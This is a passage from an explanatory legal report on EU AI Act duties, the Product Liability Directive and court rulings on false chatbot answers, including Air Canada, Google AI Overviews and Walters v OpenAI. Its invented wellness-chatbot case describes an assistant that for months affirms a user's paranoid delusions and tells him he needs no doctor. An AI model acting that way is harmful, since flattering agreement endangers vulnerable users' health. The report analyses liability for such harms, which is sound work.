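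The exclusion can also keep the hobbyist from counting as a provider. Offering his altered copy for free does not by itself exempt him. But a system is placed on the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and a hobby website without advertising or customers may not qualify. He could also be a provider if he put the system into service, but that requires supplying it to a deployer or using it himself, and Ines, as a private user, is not a deployer. Read literally, the definitions could leave him outside the Act, although he removed the warnings that might have saved her money. An authority might resist that result, and the Act would apply much more easily if his website earned money from advertising.

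### Duties by role

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider of the assistant | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | Provider of the assistant | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
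| Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content (Article 53) | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model (Article 55) | Provider of a systemic-risk model | As for Article 53 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including the rules on role changes (Article 25) | Mainly provider and deployer of the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
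| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider of a high-risk system | In practice, with the high-risk rules |

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They did not postpone Article 73, but it will cover little until those rules apply. High-risk systems that companies put on the market before the new dates will mostly stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

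The transparency duties in Article 50 concern what people know about the source of an answer. According to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* adds that deployers have duties when they use emotion recognition, sort people by biometric features, or publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Ines already knew she was talking to a chatbot, and Article 50 did not require its answer to be true. Article 50 also does not expressly apply to models, so the bank has the duty to inform her about its chatbot.

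Article 53 is more relevant to the failure in her case. It requires the maker to keep two sets of documents. The first covers training, testing and evaluation results, and goes to the authorities on request. The second is for companies that want to build on the model, and should help them understand what it can and cannot do. The evaluator's finding about invented refund rules would belong in the first set. The bank would learn of it only if the second set were detailed enough. A maker might argue that a general warning about false answers is enough, but that would give the bank nothing it could act on.

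The documentation duties do not apply to many openly released models. A maker that publishes the weights and other required information under a free and open-source licence and does not charge for the model needs neither set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The hobbyist could therefore have downloaded his model without receiving any account of its known faults.

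A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect people or businesses across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A false answer to one customer about a bank transfer is hardly a systemic risk, but the same fault across hundreds of banks might be.

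A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Ines's loss of 4,000 euros would probably not count as serious harm to property. A death could qualify if a chat assistant contributed to it, even if there were other causes.

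Whether anyone must report a user's death depends on how the Act classifies the chat assistant and its underlying model, and these classifications have little to do with the gravity of the harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. An ordinary chat assistant is not high-risk, so this duty does not apply to its provider. The model's provider must report serious incidents under Article 55 only if the model poses systemic risk. If a small company ran a companion chatbot on a smaller model and a user died, neither that company nor the model's provider would have to report the death under the Act.

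Even where Article 55 applies, the model's maker can report only the incidents it learns about. A deployer of a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, but a company running an ordinary assistant has no such duty to tell the model's maker. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit on what the maker can see the "accountability horizon", and the Act extends it only for high-risk uses.

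### How a user can become a provider

If an employer pastes fifty applications into a general chat assistant and asks it to rank the candidates, Article 25 may change the employer's role from deployer to provider of a high-risk system.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer or other third party takes over the provider's role:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
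- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changing the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

All three depend on high-risk use because the duties being transferred exist only for high-risk systems. These duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and assessing the system against the Act's requirements. If the same model is used in recruitment and to draft holiday messages, only the recruitment use creates these duties.

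What counts as changing the purpose is less clear. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the maker advertises its assistant for screening job applicants, the employer is using it as intended, and the maker is the provider of a high-risk system. If the maker's terms forbid recruitment, the employer has departed from the intended purpose. The employer could argue that a single prompt changes only how it uses the assistant, not the system's purpose. But accepting that argument would leave much of the rule without effect, because Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems, which people can turn to high-risk uses without altering any software.

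A father who asks an assistant to rank applicants for a nanny's job is acting privately, so he is not a deployer. Yet Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party", which, read literally, could include him. Requiring him to run a conformity assessment would defeat the purpose of the private-use exclusion, and an authority would probably not pursue him. In that case, nobody would have the high-risk duties for a decision that affects the applicants as much as an employer's would.

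The employer, by contrast, may acquire duties it cannot carry out, because it doesn't know how the maker trained the model and cannot test it thoroughly through a chat window. Cobbe and colleagues had criticised the draft Act for this kind of mismatch between duties and abilities. The 2026 amendments partly address this. When another party becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer holds that role for that system, but it must share documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider technical access for testing. It can be fined for refusing.

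The original provider can avoid this cooperation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a general assistant has good reason to include this statement in its terms, because it is easy to add and removes the duty to help. The employer then has the full duties of a provider and no right to the information it needs. The rule may discourage careful employers from using general assistants for recruitment, which could be its most useful effect. It does less to deter careless employers, who are unlikely to have read the maker's terms or Article 25.

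### The one-third threshold for altered models

Article 25 concerns AI systems, and the Act itself does not specify when someone who retrains a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

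Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The threshold is one third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hobbyist retrains his copy with 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is one 250,000th of the threshold, so he does not become the model's provider.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the maker used and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. For the model in the example, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, one sixtieth of the earlier value. The hobbyist remains far below it. But a company that used 10²³ FLOP to modify the model would be a provider only if the original figure was unavailable, so its role could depend on what the maker disclosed.

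The Commission chose this measure because computing is fairly easy to estimate, and using a third of the original amount to modify a model normally implies a great deal of new data, which the authorities and downstream companies would want to know about. It made the threshold relative to treat modifiers of large and small models alike, since retraining a larger model on the same data takes proportionately more computing. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

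The compute threshold suits modifications that add broad new abilities better than those that remove a safeguard. The hobbyist, for example, made the model more dangerous to Ines with very little computing. The Commission's underlying test is whether there is a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk. This leaves some room to look beyond the threshold, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. Even so, a model that gives the same wrong answer with more confidence has arguably gained no new capability. The guidelines also do not bind the Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively.

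A modifier that crosses the threshold has narrower duties than a provider that builds a model from scratch. It must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is treated as posing it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties.

When a company fine-tunes a model through its maker's API, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, according to the Commission. If the bank uploads examples and the maker's computers do the retraining, the maker may count as having modified it.

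### Teichmann's four principles

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives a rationale for dividing duties this way. Teichmann distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners who retrain a model, integrators who build it into a system, and deployers. He argues that their duties should depend on each party's control over the system, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the system, and capability to act. A model's provider should therefore look for faults that could appear in any setting, while integrators and deployers should handle the risks of a particular setting.

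In Ines's case, the principles suggest that both companies are responsible. The maker could foresee that its model would invent rules, and only the maker could change the training. The bank knew its own transfer rules, profited from the chatbot and could have tested it. This reasoning is a persuasive guide to what the bank should have done, but it describes the Act much better for high-risk systems, because the Act doesn't require the bank to test an ordinary customer chatbot for false answers.

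Teichmann also writes that Article 53 requires makers to take risk-mitigation measures before release. The Commission's guidelines, however, list documentation, copyright and the training summary under Article 53, and put risk mitigation among the duties for systemic-risk models. On the Commission's reading, if the maker of a smaller model knows about the invented refund rules, it must keep its documentation accurate but does not have to remove the fault.

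Teichmann concludes that this framework gives no party tasks it cannot perform and lets none escape responsibility by blaming another. The employer with fifty applications is a counterexample to the first claim, since it may have to assess a system that its maker refuses to explain. The second claim fails for the hobbyist. Teichmann justifies the lighter duties for open models by arguing that the maker has lost control, so the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. But the hobbyist falls below the modification threshold and may not be a provider or deployer of the system either, so the maker's duties can shrink without anyone else taking on more.

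The principles can also conflict. A company that publishes its model's weights loses control over later uses but may still gain customers and influence from the model's popularity. The principle of control would reduce the company's duties while the principle of benefit would increase them, and Teichmann does not rank the two.

Teichmann's article reports other scholars' criticism of the Act. Hacker (2024) found it unclear how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption, and Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) considered the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider one of the Act's most significant grey areas. Teichmann calls for guidance on that point but doesn't mention the Commission's one-third criterion from the year before. He suggests asking how far a model's behaviour has changed, or whether someone has adapted it for a high-risk use. Authorities would find a change in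 behaviour harder to measure than the amount of computing used, but a test based on behaviour would be more likely to cover the hobbyist.

### Who enforces the Act, and where the fines go

The Commission's AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, it also has exclusive authority over most assistants whose model and system come from the same provider or corporate group, and over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore handle the false answer Ines received if it came from the maker's app. If it came from the bank's chatbot, a national authority would examine the bank and the AI Office the maker.

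*Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* (EUbusiness, 2025) reported that the AI Office would work closely with model providers during the first year of their duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. National authorities are largely responsible for enforcing the obligations covered by the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that these guidelines do not bind those authorities but should influence how they apply Article 50.

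Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, so Marta, a bystander, has the same access as her sister. The bank can also complain to the AI Office if the maker fails to supply the required documentation. A complaint may lead to an investigation, an order to correct the system or a fine. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions and name the parties, so a complaint can also establish publicly which company failed in which duty, which the "alleged" fields in an incident database cannot do.

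The Act gives no right to compensation, so Ines cannot use it to recover the 4,000 euros. It creates duties towards the public and penalties for breaching them, and the fines that the AI Office imposes on providers of AI systems go into the EU's general budget. Ines might be able to use a finding that the bank or the maker broke the Act as evidence, but she would have to base her claim on other law, such as her contract with the bank, national negligence rules or, for some kinds of damage, the EU's Product Liability Directive.

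## Who pays for an injury under the EU Product Liability Directive

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it was not careless. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985, and Wagner (2024) calls it a complete overhaul in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. American courts have had to decide case by case whether software is a product.

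The new rules cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording set the start date a day later, so neither the old rules nor the new ones covered products launched on 9 December. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date to 9 December.

Member states must write the Directive into their own law by the same day. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. The firm expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*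 (2026).

A directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another. If a member state is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person there would have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

### Manufacturers, component makers and modifiers

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. A component is any item, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects with it. If a defective component makes the product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable too, provided the product's manufacturer agreed to include it. The Directive does not mention general-purpose models, but a model inside a chatbot fits the definition of a component.

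Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also becomes a manufacturer. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, a change must meet two conditions to be substantial. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

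These roles only partly match those in the AI Act.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model inside a chatbot | Provider of the model | Manufacturer of a component |
| Company that builds the chatbot | Provider of the system | Manufacturer |
| Company that puts its own name on a vendor's finished chatbot | Possibly only a deployer | Manufacturer |
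| Clinic that uses a chatbot under the vendor's name | Deployer | Normally not liable |
| Hobbyist who alters a model | Provider of the system, if he acts commercially | Manufacturer, if he acts commercially and the change is substantial |
| Evaluator | None | Normally not liable |
| Bystander | None | Can claim compensation |

The hobbyist falls far below the European Commission's one-third computing threshold, but a risk-based test could still cover him. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to treat system prompts and minor retraining as insubstantial changes, but heavy retraining and bypassing safeguards as substantial ones. They made the proposal for the AI Act, and courts need not follow it.

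If a chatbot's manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive lets an injured person sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, the injured person can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month of the request.

### A wellness chatbot and a psychological injury

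In an invented case, Tomas signs up for a wellness chatbot that a small company launched in February 2027. The chatbot runs on another firm's general-purpose model. For three months it agrees with his growing suspicion that his colleagues are plotting against him, and it tells him he doesn't need a doctor. A psychiatrist then diagnoses a psychotic disorder, and Tomas misses five months of work.

Psychological harm counts as damage only if it is a medically recognised condition that affects the victim's general state of health. Tomas's diagnosis meets that test, but three months of fear without a diagnosis would not. He can recover the cost of treatment and his lost income, and can claim for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

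He must next show that the chatbot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court would consider how people foreseeably use the product and what its intended users need, so it could expect more caution from a chatbot for anxious people than from one that suggests recipes. A warning that answers may be wrong does not make an unsafe product safe. The company also could not excuse the answers as unexpected, because a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

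But there is no settled standard for how a safe chatbot should respond to someone who is losing touch with reality. *Sue the chatbot good luck*, from the think tank CEPA, describes a similar hypothetical claim. It contrasts chatbots with aircraft, for which courts have had decades to work out what precautions a reasonable manufacturer takes.

Tomas also needs evidence that only the companies hold. Once he has made his claim plausible with evidence such as saved conversations and his diagnosis, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If an evaluator had warned the model's maker about this behaviour, her report could be decisive. Tomas has good reason to sue the maker as well as the wellness company, because the Directive's disclosure rules cover only defendants, while national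 law governs disclosure by third parties.

Several presumptions could then help him:

| What happens in court | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| A defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| Tomas proves a breach of a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of harm | Defect |
| Tomas proves that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
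| Tomas has established a defect, and his injury is typical of it | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The presumption about safety rules would probably not help, because the AI Act sets few safety requirements for an ordinary chatbot. Courts have also seen too few similar cases to say which injuries are typical. The last presumption suits Tomas best. The Directive's preamble names machine learning as a possible source of difficulty, and he would not have to explain how the model works. The companies could still rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that he was ill before he signed up. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits it.

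The companies would not be liable if they proved that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while they controlled the product. Their own knowledge is irrelevant, so published research on chatbots that reinforce delusions could defeat this defence. Finland does not allow the defence.

### Dividing the bill

When Tomas signed up, the chatbot asked about earlier psychotic episodes, and he falsely said he had had none. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. It might also find that a safe product should allow for predictable false answers to such questions. Suppose the court reduces his compensation by 20%, finds both companies liable and, under national law, assigns 60% of the final cost to the wellness company.

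| Item | Euros |
|---|---|
| Treatment | 6,000 |
| Lost income | 14,000 |
| Pain and suffering | 10,000 |
| Reduction for Tomas's own fault | −6,000 |
| **Compensation for Tomas** | **24,000** |
| Wellness company's final share | 14,400 |
| Model maker's final share | 9,600 |

The two companies are jointly and severally liable, so Tomas can collect the full 24,000 euros from either. If the wellness company pays, it can seek 9,600 euros from the model's maker. If the wellness company goes bankrupt, the maker owes Tomas the whole sum and will probably never recover the wellness company's share of 14,400 euros. Neither company can limit its liability to him through its terms of service. The companies would owe him the same amount even if a colleague had also worsened his condition by sending threatening messages.

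Contracts between the companies can change who bears the final cost. The Directive expressly upholds a clause that waives the right to recover compensation from a small software maker. If the clause protects a large maker, which usually writes the contract itself, the clause's effect depends on national law.

The model's maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the wellness company's instructions to the maker. If the system instructions told the model to affirm whatever users felt, the maker would have a good argument. If it succeeded, Tomas could claim only against the small wellness company, which the Directive does not require to carry insurance.

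### When an answer is only information

Both companies might argue that Tomas's injury came from words, not a product. The Directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), decided under the old rules, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. Mantrov's *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* draws the general rule that harmful contents do not make the medium defective.

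MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* expects that model makers could use this defence, but notes that the newspaper case was much simpler and did not concern a component. More importantly, a chatbot generates its answers by running software, whereas a newspaper prints what someone has written. Tomas is complaining about how the software behaved over three months, which looks like a design fault. A single wrong answer about a medicine's dose is closer to the newspaper's advice, and the outcome of that kind of case is harder to predict.

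Companies may also argue that they provide a service and only use software to deliver it, because the Directive does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* treats this arrangement as a separate route to liability.

### Harms that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Pure financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. Violations of personality rights, including harm to reputation, do not either, as Cristina Frattone explains in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

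Ines therefore cannot recover her 4,000 euros, even if she proves that the bank's chatbot was defective. Marta has no claim for her half either. If a teacher lost his job because an assistant falsely told his employer that he had a criminal record, he would have no claim under the Directive for losing the job, although he might have one if he developed a recognised illness. There could be liability if an assistant deleted someone's only copies of family photographs, but not if it deleted a company's accounts.

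The exclusion of financial loss matters more as assistants begin to act for their users. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. It also notes that under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money. Contract, defamation and negligence law therefore still govern much of the harm an assistant can do with words or payments.

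### Updates and open-source software

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, and over any updates by others that it authorises. If the model's developer had made it more agreeable in April, the wellness company would probably still be liable, because it chose a component that its supplier updates.

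A company can also be liable for failing to issue an update needed for safety, although the Directive creates no separate duty to issue updates. Releasing a safer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so companies have less reason to delay improvements. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told MLex that the Directive's concept of control ignores how software develops and how its features depend on use. The objection is weaker for a hosted chatbot, which the company can change or switch off at any time.

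An assistant launched before 9 December 2026 remains under the old rules until a substantial modification turns it into a new product. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, while a small change of tone probably would not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds a deep tension between EU product safety rules, which treat modification as a single event, and AI systems that adapt continuously. Claimants may therefore have to show which version they used and how much it differed from earlier ones. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

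Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, as does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. If the wellness company had built its chatbot on an exempt model, liability for the model's defects would fall only on the company, which chose the model and could have tested it. A large company that gives away its model's weights is not automatically exempt, because a court would have to ask whether the release was part of its business and whether the licence was truly open.

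If a hobbyist offers an altered copy of a model without any commercial activity, a person injured by the resulting chatbot has no claim under the Directive, however dangerous the changes were. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to sue, but they do not have to.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help claimants who had to prove fault. Under the proposal, courts could have presumed a causal link and ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The proposal covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it. A July 2024 revision would have increased the responsibility of companies deploying AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

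In February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025), and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed reluctance among national governments, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Frattone notes that the February announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation, but she thinks the proposal's prospects were already poor.

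The withdrawal matters most when a deployer carelessly uses a product that is not defective. Suppose a clinic gives the wellness chatbot to patients with psychosis, although the vendor's instructions rule this out, and one of them gets worse. The clinic is not a manufacturer, so the patient must prove fault and causation under national negligence law, without the Product Liability Directive's presumptions.

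The clinic could have avoided the harm at almost no cost by following the instructions, so Calabresi's reasoning favours making it pay. If patients can seldom prove their claims, the clinic has less financial reason to be careful. Frattone adds that a lack of clear rules may discourage lawsuits and lead to private settlements that obscure who was responsible.

Parliament's internal market committee called the proposed AI Liability Directive premature, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that it would have produced fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari maintains that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). But the AI Act does not provide compensation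 for injured people, and abandoning the proposal leaves the existing differences between national laws in place.

A better objection is that the proposal would have done little for the clinic's patient. He would still have had to prove fault, which the text did not define. If the chatbot was not high-risk, the court could have presumed causation only if it found that causation was excessively difficult for him to prove. The proposal's preamble also appeared to exclude harm from human decisions that an AI system had only informed. These are objections to that text more than to the aim of helping victims of careless deployers.

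In the October 2026 debate that Stanciuc describes, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer must pay for the harm. The Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective software. She called for a law that goes further by also covering testing and development.

The Commission promised to assess whether a new proposal was warranted, and Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) calls for that assessment to consider how easily families can get redress. If a defective chatbot causes a child a recognised psychological injury, the family can claim compensation from its manufacturer under the Directive. If a school carelessly gave the child a chatbot meant only for adults, the family's claim against the school would depend on national law.

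## Who answers for false statements by chat assistants

The Product Liability Directive leaves claims for lost money and damaged reputations to other areas of law, such as negligence, defamation and unfair competition. Courts in Canada, Germany, the United States and China have applied such rules to false answers from AI systems. For similar errors, they have variously held an airline, a clinic, a search company or a lawyer responsible, and in two cases they held nobody responsible.

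### Chatbots on a company's own website

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline offered no such retroactive discount and refused his claim.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In February 2024, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. It held that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used its chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered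 to compensate a B.C. man*).

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers answered that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, in a passage that Low (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

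Moffatt and Air Canada were the only parties to the case, and Moffatt did not need to find out who supplied the chatbot's software. If the supplier was at fault, the airline could try to recover the money under their contract.

A German court had to consider a supplier's role more directly. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine company whose directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, the company's chatbot told a visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither had. It also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Aesthetify said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's web texts, which contained no such claims.

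The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held Aesthetify liable on 12 May 2026. It found that the company had enough control over the chatbot because, after the association complained, the company easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". Aesthetify could have taken these steps before launch, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. Unfair competition law also made the company answerable for its contractor. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay the association 260 euros in costs. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

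DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two cases as early signs that judges will hold chatbot answers to the same standards as fixed text on a website. They are also the easiest cases for holding the deployer responsible, because each chatbot made a false statement about its own company's fares or staff, and the company already knew the truth. Ines could make the same argument against her bank, whose chatbot misstated the bank's transfer rules.

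### Google's AI Overviews

Google adds AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results. In January 2026, the publishers of a German online bookshop found the overview that appeared when someone searched for the shop's name with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, and connected it with subscription traps run by unrelated companies. The first source it listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

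The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, a Munich regional court issued an interim injunction prohibiting Google from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Each breach carries a fine of up to 250,000 euros, but the injunction awards no damages. Under the rule the court applied, a judge can order anyone who unlawfully interferes with another's rights to stop, whether or not they were at fault.

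Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information. An ordinary search engine in Germany has to act only once someone tells it about an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this protection to the overview, which reworded and reordered the results and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, since Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

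It added that Google was also a provider under the AI Act, but the Act gave the publishers no claim. They won under German law protecting companies' reputations.

At the hearing, Google also argued that users could check an overview by following its links, and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The overview was likewise complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

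The judges reasoned that the publishers could not demand a retraction from the linked websites, because those websites had not made the false statement. So if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false statement that took some work to disprove. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check began only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources.

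Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). This does not address the court's finding that the linked pages never connected the publishers with the other companies. Tech Times reported on 12 June that Google would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

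Four days after the Munich ruling, the Regional Court Berlin II took Google's side of the argument and rejected trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin judges thought that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the search company only supplies the technical framework. The firm considers this view closer to how search works and warns that wider liability could lead companies to suppress too much.

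Oxford Law Blogs describes the Munich and Hamm rulings and two earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg as converging. The Berlin decision makes that description premature, although it concerned different claims. The Munich reasoning is more convincing when the AI adds a connection that no source made. If an AI overview had faithfully repeated a newspaper's mistake, the Berlin view would be stronger, and the injured company could at least sue the newspaper.

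### Two cases that the AI company won

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The ABA Journal reports that a judge in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him on 19 May 2025.

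Two of the judge's three grounds concern who is responsible. She found that OpenAI had neither been negligent nor acted with "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. She also found that the answer was not defamatory. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, and the judge applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position.

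Riehl had unusually good reasons to doubt ChatGPT's accusation. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that AI models invent things and had seen several of OpenAI's warnings. Riehl also knew that the version he was using had no information as recent as the lawsuit. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

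The ruling therefore offers little guidance on cases with a more trusting reader. Suppose an employer had asked ChatGPT about Walters, seen the same warnings, believed the answer and turned him down for a job. A reasonable reader in the employer's position might well have taken the accusation as fact. The warnings would not have protected Walters, who was not using the chatbot, because they did not make the employer doubt the answer.

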